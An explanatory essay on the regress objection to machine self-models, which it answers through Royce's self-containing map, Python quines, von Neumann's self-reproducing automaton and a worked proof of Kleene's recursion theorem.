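# Can a Machine Contain a Complete Model of Itself? The Infinite-Regress Objection and the Fixed-Point Reply

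## Why does a machine that models itself seem to need an ever-larger model?

A self-model is any data that a machine uses to represent itself. A phone that tracks its own battery level has a very small one. A walking robot may have a larger one, with the lengths of its legs and the positions of its joints. Both leave out nearly everything about the machine, and a simple argument suggests that no self-model could be complete. The model is part of the machine, so a complete model would have to include a model of the model, then a model of that, and so on forever, and no finite machine has room for such a series. Yet computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot do, shows that finite programs can obtain their own full text and compute with it.

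Both could be right, because a "complete" self-model can mean two things. A program's *description* is the finite list of instructions that determines what it does, or a number that encodes that list. Programmers call the text source code, and logicians call the number an index. A running machine's *state* is everything in its memory at one moment. For example, a program that counts visitors at a museum door might have a four-line description: start at zero, wait for the sensor, add one, go back to waiting. The state includes the number 37 after the 37th visitor and 38 after the next, while the four lines stay the same. A complete self-model could therefore be a complete record of the description or of the state, and people who argue about self-models often have different ones in mind.

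Self-models also differ in level. *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist John Case, counts a machine's wiring diagram or program text as a low-level self-model and a description of how the machine tends to behave as a higher-level one. Case's higher-level example for a machine is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function", and for a person, that he is grumpy on waking 85% of the time. Case treats the low-level model as more basic because a strong enough mathematical theory with access to it may be able to prove higher-level facts. The regress argument is aimed at complete low-level models. A partial self-model, such as a record of battery level, doesn't need to include itself.

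### The argument, step by step

Case summarizes the argument on one slide, which shows a machine M with a model of M inside it, a model of that model further in, and dots to indicate that the nesting continues. The conclusion written underneath is that M would be infinite and therefore not a machine, so M cannot contain a model of itself. The full argument, including the steps the drawing leaves implicit, is as follows.

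1. A machine has finitely many parts.
2. Suppose that some machine M contains a complete model of M. The model is then one of M's parts.
3. A complete model of M includes a model of every part of M.
4. So the model of M includes a model of itself.
5. This inner model must be complete as well, since any gap in it would be a gap in the model around it. It therefore includes a further model, which includes another, and the series has no last member.
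6. Each model in the series is a separate part of M, smaller than the one that surrounds it.
7. So M has infinitely many parts, which contradicts the first premise. No machine contains a complete model of itself.

This is the containment objection. Few people will dispute its first premise, because a physical computer has limited memory and a program is a finite text. The objection depends mainly on what completeness requires (step 3) and on the claim that every model in the series takes up a new part of the machine (step 6). Both seem right if a model works like a photograph. A photograph of a room needs a separate patch for each thing it shows, including one for itself if it hangs in the room. But the objection assumes, without establishing, that every model has to work this way.

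Sentences that refer to themselves have long caused trouble, beginning with the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Case raises the matter to find out whether machines that use their own mechanism as data run into a similar paradox. In the slides, Case does not dispute the conclusion that a machine cannot contain a complete model of itself, and then asks whether it could make one *outside* itself.

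### The objection in agent foundations

The containment objection is close to common knowledge in agent foundations, the field that tries to say mathematically what it is for a system to hold beliefs and pursue goals. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) imagines an agent called Cai that sees a sequence of colours and tries to predict the next one. Cai hypothesizes that the world is a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or grey, which change according to fixed local rules, and that Cai itself is the black tile in the middle. One tile with three possible colours cannot carry out Cai's reasoning, so either Cai's computation happens outside the grid or the world is much more complicated than Cai's model of it.

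Bensinger says in a footnote that this should not be surprising. "An agent cannot explicitly represent itself in its totality", he writes, because it would then have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. This differs a little from Case's drawing, which shows parts inside parts. Bensinger describes an activity, representing, that is applied to itself, and it is less obvious that each round of an activity needs a new part.

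Readers of the post disputed the footnote at once and interpreted it in different ways. One called it obviously false because a program can include an exact description of itself by quining (a quine is a program that prints its own text). Another replied that a quine reproduces the program's description, its source code, but not its state, the contents of the machine's registers and main memory. If a neural network fails at some task, this commenter added, the code that defines how its neurons behave and learn will probably not explain the failure, and one has to examine the trained network in memory. A further comment restated the footnote as the claim that no region of a map can show the whole map in perfect detail, since that would take an infinite sequence of smaller and smaller maps.

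*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent called Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, with an agent called Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web version of the same material, applies this to Emmy herself. A model of the world in every detail would have to include her in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as she is, so it could not fit inside her head.

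The standard theory of rational belief assumes an agent in Alexei's position. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, does this with every environment that a computer could generate, which is possible only because no computer could run AIXI itself. Emmy cannot store even one correct hypothesis, so the procedure gives her nothing to start with.

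The sentence about the agent's head makes a stronger claim than the rest of the paper, though. Demski and Garrabrant allow that, under some definitions, an agent smaller than the world could still contain the right model of it. The agent might know the true physical laws and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Elsewhere they write down a toy agent whose program refers to its own source code by quining, so they can hardly mean that no agent can have its own program available to it. The sentence rules out a self-model that includes every detail, where each detail takes up room.

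### Royce's map of England

Josiah Royce (1855–1916), an American idealist philosopher, put forward the map in the comment thread in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), the supplementary essay to the first volume of *The World and the Individual*. He asks the reader to suppose that someone levels and smooths a piece of English ground and draws on it an exact map of England, with a detail for every detail on the country's surface, natural or artificial. Because the map is itself on that surface, it must contain a picture of itself, which must contain another, "and so on without limit". An observer who found a map with no further map inside it would know that the map-maker had failed to make an exact one.

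Suppose a plot of ground is 10 metres wide, and a map of the plot at a scale of 1:10 lies on it between the 4-metre and 5-metre marks. The map is 1 metre wide, and the smallest dot the printer can make is 1 millimetre across.

| Map | Stretch of ground it covers | Width | Dots across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the plot | 4 m to 5 m | 1 m | 1,000 |
| Its picture of itself | 4.4 m to 4.5 m | 10 cm | 100 |
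| The picture within that | 4.44 m to 4.45 m | 1 cm | 10 |
| The next | 4.444 m to 4.445 m | 1 mm | 1 |
| The next | 4.4444 m to 4.4445 m | 0.1 mm | none |

The series stops after the 1-millimetre copy, which is a single dot and shows nothing. But the map has already failed at the first copy, which loses detail. That 10-centimetre picture is only 100 dots across and has to show a map 1,000 dots across, so each dot must stand for ten. A better printer only postpones the end of the series. With dots a thousandth of a millimetre wide, there is room for three more copies, the last of which is again a single dot.

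If we set the printer aside, we can give the ground and the map unlimited detail, as Royce does when he supposes the space to be infinitely divisible. The map shows the point *x* metres along the plot at 4 + *x*/10 metres. Every point has a place on the map and no two points share one, so nothing is missing. The nested maps never run out, but they need no extra ground, since each lies wholly inside the one before. They close in on one spot, which Royce calls a limiting point. The map shows this point at its actual position, so *x* = 4 + *x*/10, which gives *x* = 40/9, or 4.444… metres. Mathematicians call an input that a function returns unchanged a *fixed point* of the function. The endless nesting involves no contradiction, though it would be strange to find such a map in a real field.

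Royce took the reason from the German mathematician Richard Dedekind, who defined an infinite system as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of a part of itself. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense, because pairing each number with its double matches them one to one with the even numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 can't be matched with the even numbers among them, because there are only five. No finite system can be paired with a part of itself, and this gives a shorter proof of Case's conclusion. Suppose M has a thousand parts and the model has a separate element for each. The model then takes up a thousand parts, but M also needs at least one part outside the model, such as the mechanism that reads it, so M would need at least 1,001 parts. This proof doesn't rely on models within models, but it does assume that the model uses a separate element for each part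 of the machine, which is part of Royce's definition of an exact map.

Royce quotes with approval an example from Dedekind. For any thought *s* that Dedekind has, there is the further thought that *s* can be an object of his thought. This second thought differs from the first, and it too can be an object of thought. Dedekind concluded that the totality of possible objects of his thought was infinite. Much the same series appears in Bensinger's footnote, where its endlessness counts as proof that the thing cannot exist.

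Case and Royce in effect agree that anything containing an exact part-for-part model of itself is infinite. Case concludes on the slide that machines contain no such model because they are finite. Peters (2008) recounts in *Resemblance made absolutely exact* that Royce's essay was part of a dispute with the English idealist F. H. Bradley, who regarded endless series of this kind as a sign that thought had gone wrong. Royce reasoned in the other direction from Case, wanting to show that an infinite whole could be orderly and definite, and he claimed that the universe contains a perfect image of itself. He was more careful about people, writing that a self has this structure in its complete expression but not in our mental life from one instant to the next. So even Royce doesn't support the idea that a brain or a computer's memory could hold such a model at a given moment.

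### When a regress is vicious

An infinite regress is a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to the next. Pointing out a regress does not by itself refute anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives two examples. The usual axioms of arithmetic give every number a successor different from all the numbers before it, so there are infinitely many numbers, and hardly anyone objects. If every event is caused by an earlier event, the same reasoning yields infinitely many past events, which is open to objection because the evidence suggests that time began a finite time ago. Infinitely many events could still fit into a finite past if the gaps between them kept shrinking, but not if there is a shortest length of time in which anything can change.

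The second regress is vicious because of a fact about its subject matter that people already had reason to believe. Philosophers call this a local vice. A theory that implies infinitely many things of some kind is in trouble if only finitely many exist. Some regresses are worse, because the principles that generate them contradict one another whatever the subject. The calculation with the 10-metre plot shows that Royce's map contains no such contradiction. Its regress becomes vicious when the drawing surface has a smallest dot, which plays the same role as the shortest length of time. A machine's memory always has a smallest unit, the bit.

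For a regress to threaten a finite thing, each step must also add something *to the thing*. Bradley's regress illustrates this condition. If an apple is red because it is bound to the property of redness, then it is also true that the apple is bound to redness, and this new truth seems to require another binding, and so on. Daniel Nolan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that a single state of the world can make all of these statements true. There would then be endlessly many descriptions of one red apple, which is not a problem in itself. The containment objection assumes that "M models M" and "M models M's model of M" require two different pieces of M. They do in Royce's map, because a map shows a thing by setting aside an area for it. Whether they do in a computer depends on how the computer does its modelling.

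### Three objections under one name

People who say that a machine cannot fully model itself may have any of three difficulties in mind, and they often switch between them. The containment objection, shown in Case's drawing, is that a complete self-model must contain a copy of itself and so be infinite. This is a claim about how models are built.

The size objection is that a part of a machine has fewer possible states than the whole machine, so it cannot have a different state for each state of the whole. This objection does not depend on copies within copies. MIRI's line about the agent's head is closest to this objection, since its point is that the self-model would have to be as big as the agent. Clever encoding does not obviously help, because the part has too few distinct states, whatever those states represent.

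The simulation objection is about time. A machine that predicts its own behaviour by running a copy of itself never finishes, because the copy must also run a copy to make its prediction, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant describe a version with two agents, in which each tries to predict the other by running the other's computation, and the result is an infinite loop. Bensinger's footnote belongs under this objection if "representing itself" means something the agent does rather than something it stores.

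Answering one of these objections does not answer the others. If a finite program can have its own complete text to work with, that would count heavily against the containment objection as applied to descriptions, but the text of the museum's counting program does not show whether the count is at 37 or 38. If a machine had unlimited memory, the size objection would no longer apply, because part of an infinite memory can have as many possible states as the whole, and the nested maps would all fit. Even then, a machine that predicted itself by running itself would never finish.

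## How can a program write out its own text without storing a copy of it?

The containment objection assumes that a machine needs a new piece of itself for every round of self-modelling. The simplest test of this assumption is a quine, a program that prints exactly its own text without taking any input. Most programmers consider it cheating for a quine to read its own source file and print it, since the operating system then finds and supplies the text. A proper quine has to build the text from its own instructions and data.

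The obvious method, quoting the program's whole text inside a print command, fails. In Python, a common programming language, `print('hello')` displays the word hello, and `print('T')` does the same for any text T. The five letters of `print`, the two brackets and the two quotation marks always make the program nine characters longer than T, so it cannot print itself this way.

Putting one quotation inside another doesn't help. The 23-character program `print('print("hello")')` displays the 14-character program `print("hello")`, so the gap is still nine. If we wrap a third `print` around it, the new program displays the old one and is again at least nine characters longer than its output. A text with infinitely many nested quotations would have no such gap, but it would be infinite, like the series of maps within Royce's map of England.

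### One text, two uses

The way out is to store less than the whole program and to use the stored part twice. Here is the method in English:

> Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes the phrase once plain and once in quotation marks, which reproduces the whole line. The quoted words make up only about half of it.

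Logicians distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. "Paris is a large city" uses "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. The line above uses its phrase as an instruction and also mentions it as something to write down. The philosopher W. V. Quine built a paradox on the same pattern: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. Douglas Hofstadter named self-printing programs after him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

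In Python, the method gives this program of 31 characters:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program consists of two instructions with a semicolon between them. The first gives the name `s` to the 16 characters inside the quotation marks. The second, `print(s%s)`, fills in a template and prints the result. When a percent sign stands between two texts, Python puts the text on the right into the gap in the text on the left. Here both texts are `s`, so Python fills the gap in `s` with `s`.

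In the template, `%r` marks the gap, and whatever fills it appears in quotation marks. `%%` produces one ordinary percent sign, because Python would treat a single `%` as the start of a gap. Python processes the template from left to right.

| Piece of the template | What Python writes | Characters so far |
|---|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` | 2 |
| `%r` | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` | 20 |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` | 28 |
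| `%%` | `%` | 29 |
| `s)` | `s)` | 31 |

Joined together, the pieces in the middle column are the program. (`print` also ends the line, so for an exact match the program file needs a line break at its end.)

Python fills only the gaps in the template and copies the inserted text without interpreting it. This prevents a regress in the second row, where the inserted copy contains a `%r` of its own. If Python filled that gap too, it would insert another copy with another gap and never finish. Python uses the `s` on the left of the percent sign as instructions and the `s` on the right as data.

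The program avoids the nine-character problem because its stored string spells out only the rest of the program, with the two-character mark `%r` standing for the string itself. Apart from the string and its quotation marks, the program has 13 characters. The string repeats those 13, with one extra percent sign, and adds the two characters of `%r`, which makes 16.

Anything we add to the program has to appear twice. If we want it to print its own text and then the sum of 2 and 2, we have to add the 11 characters `;print(2+2)` both inside the string and outside it, so the program grows from 31 characters to 53. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) say that self-referential systems in general grow at twice the usual rate, because every new function needs code in the working part and again in the description.

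### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A machine that builds copies of itself faces the same difficulty as a program that prints its own text. John von Neumann solved it by the same method in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, more than a decade before Hamish Dewar wrote the first known quine at the University of Edinburgh in the 1960s. After von Neumann's death, Arthur Burks assembled the book from von Neumann's 1949 lectures and an unfinished manuscript of 1952–53, and it appeared in 1966.

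Von Neumann started from two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a full plan of it and the rules for carrying out the plan. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last. The second is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that evolution has produced more complicated ones over many generations.

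To study the question, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including girders, "muscles" that contract when stimulated, and organs that weld parts together or cut them apart. The blueprint of a machine is a long chain of girders, on which a side piece means 1 and a missing one means 0.

The machine has three sections. The constructor A takes the blueprint of any machine X and builds X from the floating parts, using up the blueprint as it goes. The copier B turns one blueprint into two identical ones, link by link, whatever the blueprint describes. The controller C switches on A and B in the right order, attaches the finished X to the remaining blueprint and releases them. Given a blueprint of A+B+C, the machine therefore builds a copy of itself with that same blueprint attached.

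| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | One machine A+B+C and one blueprint of A+B+C |
| B copies the blueprint without interpreting it | One machine, two blueprints |
| A interprets one blueprint, builds what it describes and uses it up | Two machines, one blueprint |
| C attaches the remaining blueprint to the new machine and releases it | A parent without a blueprint, and an offspring with one |

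The parent can't reproduce again, because it has given its blueprint away. Burks points out that B could make three copies instead of two, which would leave parent and offspring with one each. The order of the steps doesn't matter much. In the later manuscript, von Neumann has A build first and B copy afterwards.

Von Neumann expected readers to suspect a vicious circle, since C seems to depend on X and X now includes C. He answered that he had defined A and B before mentioning this particular X, and had defined C in terms that apply to any X. One can therefore design the three sections without knowing which blueprint they will receive. Once the design is finished, one can write down its blueprint and attach it.

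The blueprint describes A, B and C. It doesn't describe the blueprint. The offspring still gets one, because B makes it by copying.

In the manuscript, von Neumann replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells, each always in one of 29 states. Suppose a machine fits into a rectangle *α* cells wide and *β* cells high. A complete blueprint lists the state of each of the *αβ* cells, along with six numbers for the rectangle's size and position. Even if every number took up only one cell, the blueprint would need 2*αβ* + 12 cells, including the commas between the numbers and the full stop at the end. A machine of 10 by 10 cells has only 100 cells, but its blueprint would need 212. So no machine in this scheme can fit its own blueprint inside the rectangle that the blueprint describes.

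Von Neumann avoided this problem by attaching the blueprint outside the rectangle. The copier has a fixed size but can copy a chain of any length, just as a person with a pencil can copy a book too long to memorize. He identified this copying step as what overcomes the rule that a builder must be larger than what it builds.

Zhang and colleagues match the parts of a Python quine to von Neumann's machine. The filling-in operation corresponds to the constructor, `%r` to the copier, `print` to the controller and the stored string to the blueprint. The match is rough, because Python builds and copies in one pass through the template, while von Neumann's machine builds and copies in separate steps. But both designs use a description twice, interpreting it once and copying it once without interpreting it. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, this double use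 avoids an infinite regress of descriptions.

The general design dates to 1948, according to the same history. The grid version was far too large for the computers of the time, at about 200,000 cells for the machine and its blueprint together. The first working implementation, with some simplifications, came in 1995.

Cells use DNA in the same two ways. To make a protein, a cell reads a stretch of DNA as instructions. Before it divides, it copies all its DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters encode. The dates make it doubtful that DNA inspired von Neumann's blueprint, because Watson and Crick didn't publish DNA's structure until 1953, although Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) write in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that it did. Von Neumann did have heredity in mind. He noted that an accidental change to a blueprint passes to later generations, and that it usually leaves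 them sterile if it affects the plan of A, B or C. If the blueprint also describes another device, D, a change to that part produces descendants that reproduce normally but carry an altered D.

### Rosen's charge of paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing automaton is paradoxical. Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, quotes his claim that the notion "appears to contain an internal inconsistency" and examines possible reasons for it.

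Rosen represented an automaton as a function from the materials it receives to the things it produces. If the automaton produces itself, the function must be one of its own outputs. In set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, a function is a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and its output. The function that doubles numbers, for instance, contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and so on. If an automaton *f* turns some material *m* into *f*, then *f* contains the pair (*m*, *f*). This raises the containment objection again, with pairs in place of maps, because the pair contains *f*, which contains the pair again, and nobody could finish writing *f* out.

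Löfgren reports a 1966 reply by Guttman, who accepted that exact self-reproduction was a problem but saw no logical difficulty in an automaton producing one slightly different from itself, however small the difference. Löfgren shows that this doesn't always avoid the problem. Suppose that *f* turns *m* into an improved automaton *g*, which does everything *f* does and a little more. Then *g* contains all the pairs in *f*, including (*m*, *g*), so *g* contains itself.

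Löfgren himself replies that a set that contains itself in this roundabout way isn't contradictory. Set theorists usually exclude such sets with the axiom of restriction. The other axioms neither prove nor refute it, so a mathematician can drop it and accept sets that contain themselves without causing any new contradiction. The simplest of these sets has itself as its only member. Löfgren proves that his strictest form of self-reproduction amounts to exactly this set, which he calls a Quine individual, after the philosopher the programs are also named for.

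That shows the idea is consistent, but not how to build a self-reproducing machine. Löfgren's distinction between two kinds of self-reproduction is more useful for that. In what he calls "complete" self-reproduction, nothing comes from outside. Von Neumann's kind assumes a supply of parts and a way of interpreting the blueprint, and Löfgren says it involves no logical difficulty.

The quine computes a function whose only output is a string of 31 characters. A string isn't a function, so the function doesn't contain itself, and we can write it out in full within ordinary set theory. The string determines the function only when Python interprets it. Rosen's loop appears if we replace a program's text with the function that the text stands for, but neither a quine nor von Neumann's machine requires this.

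### The premise that fails

The containment objection works only if a complete model includes itself and each included model takes up a new part of the machine. Whether both can be true depends on what "includes" means.

A knitting pattern might print every row of a scarf, or it might print four rows and add "repeat until the scarf is two metres long". Both patterns are complete in the sense that a knitter could work out the 200th row from either one, but only the first has a separate line for that row.

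The same goes for the quine. If including something means having a separate piece for it, the string doesn't include itself, because no 16 characters inside it match its own 16 characters. It is then false that a complete description must include itself. If including something means having enough information to produce it, the string does include itself, through the gap and the instruction to fill it. But it is then false that each included description takes up a new part of the machine. Either way, the series of ever-smaller models never starts, because a complete description needs only enough information to generate a copy of itself, not an explicit copy.

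The shorter proof from Dedekind's definition of infinity fails at a similar point, because it applies only to models with a separate element for each part. In the quine, the two characters `%r` stand for 18 characters of the finished text, so the string can be shorter than the program.

A description that has to generate part of itself may be incomplete at first, but one substitution completes it. The computer then has all 31 characters in memory and can look up the 20th or count the brackets. The pictures within Royce's map, by contrast, never end. Generating the text changes the computer's memory, but the text describes only the program, which hasn't changed. Describing the memory as well is a harder problem.

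Other work makes a similar distinction. Calude and colleagues take it as obvious that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but say that it can contain an algorithmic representation of itself that is good enough for the system to simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues say that a language model that modified itself would have to be able to recover an adequate description of its own structure. This description need not be a literal copy of every weight (the numbers the model acquired in training).

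### Case's robot and its mirror

Case gives a different explanation of how a machine can have a complete self-model. The machine can make the model outside itself, with a mirror or by replication. The slides show a robot with a transparent front facing a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its whole mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for left-right reversal. It can then use the copy in any computation its designers have built in.

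On the web page *Machine Self-Reference*, Case says that the regress doesn't arise because the robot projects its copy outside itself. Programs usually have no mirror, so Case suggests a mechanism for them similar to the one that single-celled organisms use to reproduce.

That second method is von Neumann's, and Case's explanation of it agrees with the one above. A program that replicates its text contains a description of part of itself and generates the rest. It makes the full copy while it runs and doesn't store it beforehand.

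A robot with a mirror doesn't need to carry a description of itself, because it can read its mechanism off its own body. Von Neumann considered letting a machine inspect itself in this way but decided against it, because his copier would have to stimulate each cell to find out its state, and a live machine, unlike a blueprint, might react by changing before the copying was finished. He also thought it "very likely" that any method of copying a machine without a blueprint would lead to logical paradoxes, though he gave no proof. Calude and colleagues likewise hold that a system cannot in general obtain its own description by self-inspection.

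Case's robot avoids these difficulties because looking in a mirror doesn't disturb its mechanism and its transparent front makes every part visible. Calude and colleagues argue, in part, that no algorithm can work out the rules of every system from the system's behaviour, but the robot can see its rules directly. An ordinary computer can similarly read a program from its memory, because reading a stored character doesn't change it. So self-inspection can work for descriptions, provided the machine can read the description without altering it.

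The two explanations also differ on whether the copy has to be outside. Python assembles the quine's 31 characters in the computer's memory before displaying them, and a slightly different program could keep them there and display nothing. The copy would then be outside the program's text but inside the computer.

Case's later slides give an even clearer example, an idealized picture of human self-reflection in which Case fixes the mirror and board to the front of the robot and counts them as part of a new robot. The copy is now part of the robot, but there is still no regress. A complete description of the new robot's mechanism has to include the board but not what the robot has written on it, just as a laptop's circuit diagram shows the memory chips but not the owner's files. The regress would return only if the model also had to show the writing on the board, because the model *is* that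 writing. Keeping the board outside the robot avoids that problem, but describing only the mechanism avoids it wherever the board is.

### The missing interpreter

Sceptics object that a quine leaves out the most important part of the machine. The 31 characters do nothing without the Python interpreter, the program that reads Python text and carries out its instructions, and the quine doesn't print the interpreter. Perhaps the description looks complete only because the interpreter does most of the computation.

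This complaint is fair for some quines. In some languages an empty file is a program that prints nothing, so it is a quine. One contestant entered an empty file in the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest as the world's smallest self-reproducing program, and won the prize for the worst abuse of the rules. We could also invent a language in which the letter `q` means "print the text of this program". The program `q` would then be a quine, but the interpreter would do everything. Von Neumann warned against this kind of choice, saying that "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it" if the elementary parts of a self-reproducing machine can already do what whole organisms do.

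The 31-character quine needs much less from its interpreter. Python has to store a text, put one text into another, add quotation marks and display the result. It can do these things with any text, and none of them involves looking up the running program.

We can also add the interpreter to the description. Suppose it is a program of a million characters, written in the basic instructions of some processor. We combine it with our short script into a single program and apply the same method to the whole. The stored string must now also contain the interpreter, so the new quine is a little over two million characters long, and it prints the interpreter along with the script. The processor's circuit diagram is also a finite text, and we could include it in the same way, which would add twice its length to the quine.

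A printed circuit diagram doesn't run programs. Unlike a quine, von Neumann's machine gives each offspring a working interpreter, because the constructor A interprets blueprints and the blueprint describes A. A living cell's DNA encodes the machinery that reads DNA, but when the cell divides, each daughter cell also inherits some of the existing machinery, without which the DNA would be useless.

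Even von Neumann's blueprint is incomplete. It specifies where the muscles go, but it doesn't make them contract when stimulated. In the grid version, it gives each cell's state but not the rule for changing it. Von Neumann thought that exact descriptions of his dozen parts would fit on two printed pages, which the machine could easily carry, but adding them wouldn't help the muscles contract. At some level the description has to stop and rely on things that simply behave in a certain way, whether these are the commands of a programming language, the instructions of a processor or the laws of physics.

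Von Neumann took the parts for granted, and he acknowledged that doing so throws away half of the problem, "and it may be the more important half". Löfgren adds that any explanation of the parts will need other terms, which must be taken for granted in turn. He tried to close this chain with his complete self-reproduction, which led him to sets that contain themselves.

None of this revives the containment objection, because there are finitely many layers between a Python program and the physics of the chip, and the text for each is finite. Full plans of someone else's machine have the same gap, since they depend on a reader who understands the notation and on materials that behave as expected, yet nobody concludes that complete plans of a machine are impossible.

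But the objection does limit what we can prove with a quine, because the quine's text is a complete description only for a given interpreter. Under a different interpreter, the same 31 characters could cause an error or do something else, and the text doesn't determine which interpreter is running the program.

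## What does Kleene's recursion theorem prove, and how?

A quine does only one thing with its own text, which is to print it. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved something much more general: whatever a program can do with a text, some program does with its own. It can measure its text, search it, translate it or compare it with another. Kleene gave this result very little space. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that the statement and the whole proof take up the last two lines of a section in a short paper on notations for infinite numbers. Kleene used the theorem on the next page, and Moschovakis discusses eighteen results, from many parts of logic, in which it plays an important role. (It is the "second" recursion theorem because Kleene had another, about functions defined in terms of themselves.)

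### The statement

Suppose we write a program *p* that takes two inputs, the text of some program and a piece of ordinary data. It might count the characters in the text, or check whether the data matches it. The recursion theorem says that there is a program *e*, with only the ordinary input, that does exactly what *p* would do if someone handed it the text of *e*:

> For every program *p* there is a program *e* such that, for every input *x*, run(*e*, *x*) = run(*p*, *e*, *x*).

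Here run(*e*, *x*) is the output of program *e* on input *x*, and run(*p*, *e*, *x*) is the output of *p* on the two inputs *e* and *x*. Textbooks use φ with the program as a subscript, and usually treat programs as numbers, but the content is the same. Some programs never halt on some inputs and so give no output, which is why mathematicians say a program computes a *partial function*. The equals sign therefore means that either both sides give the same output or neither gives any.

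The program *p* specifies what to do with the text, and *e* does that with its own text. Anyone writing *p* can therefore assume the text is available. Moschovakis quotes the logician Leo Harrington's summary, "You need a number z̃? You got it!", where *z̃* is our *e*.

The theorem supplies a new program, *e*, rather than giving *p* access to its own text. Someone has to build *e*, and a program built without the necessary parts gains nothing from the theorem.

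### Filling in an input

The proof needs one tool. Take a program that reads two numbers, *v* and *x*, and multiplies them. To turn it into a program that multiplies by 7, we can delete *v* from the list of inputs and add the line "*v* := 7" at the top. This works for any program and any value, and we don't have to understand the program to do it. Kleene's s-m-n theorem says that a program can do the editing for us. (The name comes from his notation for filling in *m* inputs and leaving *n* open.) If *S* is the editing program and *a* is the value to fill in, then

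> run(*S*(*p*, *a*), *x*) = run(*p*, *a*, *x*).

Programmers call this specialisation. Karper (2013), in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability*, describes it as fixing one value in source code that would have allowed others.

*S* edits a program's text without running the program, so *S* always finishes, even when the program would run forever. The value *a* can be any data, including a program's text, so *S*(*p*, *p*) is the program *p* with its own text filled in as its first input.

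Applying a program to a program's text in this way is ordinary engineering. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) describes three uses of *S* that Yoshihiko Futamura proposed in 1971. An interpreter takes a program and some data, so using *S* to fix the program input gives a translated version of that program that needs only the data. Fixing the first input of *S* itself to be the interpreter gives a compiler, which does such translations. Fixing that input to be *S* gives a program that makes compilers. A group in Copenhagen got all three working in 1985.

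### The proof

Suppose we have *p*. We write a program *q* with two inputs:

```
read v, x
w := S(v, v)
do what p does with w and x
```

Now let *e* be *S*(*q*, *q*). The editing recipe tells us what *e* looks like. It has lost the input *v* and gained a line that sets *v* to the text of *q*:

```
read x
v := 'the text of q'
w := S(v, v)
do what p does with w and x
```

When *e* runs, its third line computes *S*(*q*, *q*), which is the text of *e*. The instructions of *p* then go to work on that text. To check this formally, we follow *e* on an arbitrary input *x*:

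| Equality | Reason |
|---|---|
| run(*e*, *x*) = run(*S*(*q*, *q*), *x*) | *e* is *S*(*q*, *q*) |
| = run(*q*, *q*, *x*) | *S* fills in the first input of *q* with the text of *q* |
| = run(*p*, *S*(*q*, *q*), *x*) | *q* computes *S*(*v*, *v*) and hands it to *p*, and here *v* is *q* |
| = run(*p*, *e*, *x*) | *e* is *S*(*q*, *q*) |

The proof isn't circular, because we can write *q* as soon as we have *p* and *S*, before *e* exists. It doesn't involve a regress either, because the second line of *e* stores the text of *q*, which is shorter than *e* and contains no copy of *e*. As in the quine, the same text occurs once as instructions and once as data, and a single substitution produces the rest.

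Moschovakis admits that the proof has always seemed "too short and tricky", and says that logicians have worked hard to explain how anyone would find it. When some of Kleene's students asked him, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. The proof is easier for a reader who already knows quines, because in Python `s%s` fills the gap in a template with the template itself, and *S*(*q*, *q*) does the same with programs.

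In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss proves the theorem another way, by explicitly building the required programs for a simple machine whose instructions and data are strings of symbols. This proof doesn't need to code programs as numbers. Jones explains that it replaces *S* with two smaller tools. One turns a text into a program that writes that text, and the other turns a program *r* into a program that runs *r* on the text of *r*.

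Neither proof uses a universal program, that is, a program that can run any other program from its text. This matters for the regress objection because it means that obtaining a description is easier than executing one. Jones carries out the construction in a language called TINY, which has no loops or tests, only assignments and a few operations for taking data structures apart and putting them together. Karper discusses a language called FOR, in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts, so every program halts. He proves that no FOR program can run every FOR program. But *S* is simple enough to write in FOR, so Kleene's proof still works, and a FOR program can use its own text.

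### Programs that measure and recognise themselves

The following Python program reports its own length:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print(len(t))';t=s%s;print(len(t))
```

The first instruction stores a template of 25 characters. The second, `t=s%s`, fills the template with itself and names the result `t`, so `t` is the text of the whole program. The third counts the characters in `t` and prints 49, the program's correct length.

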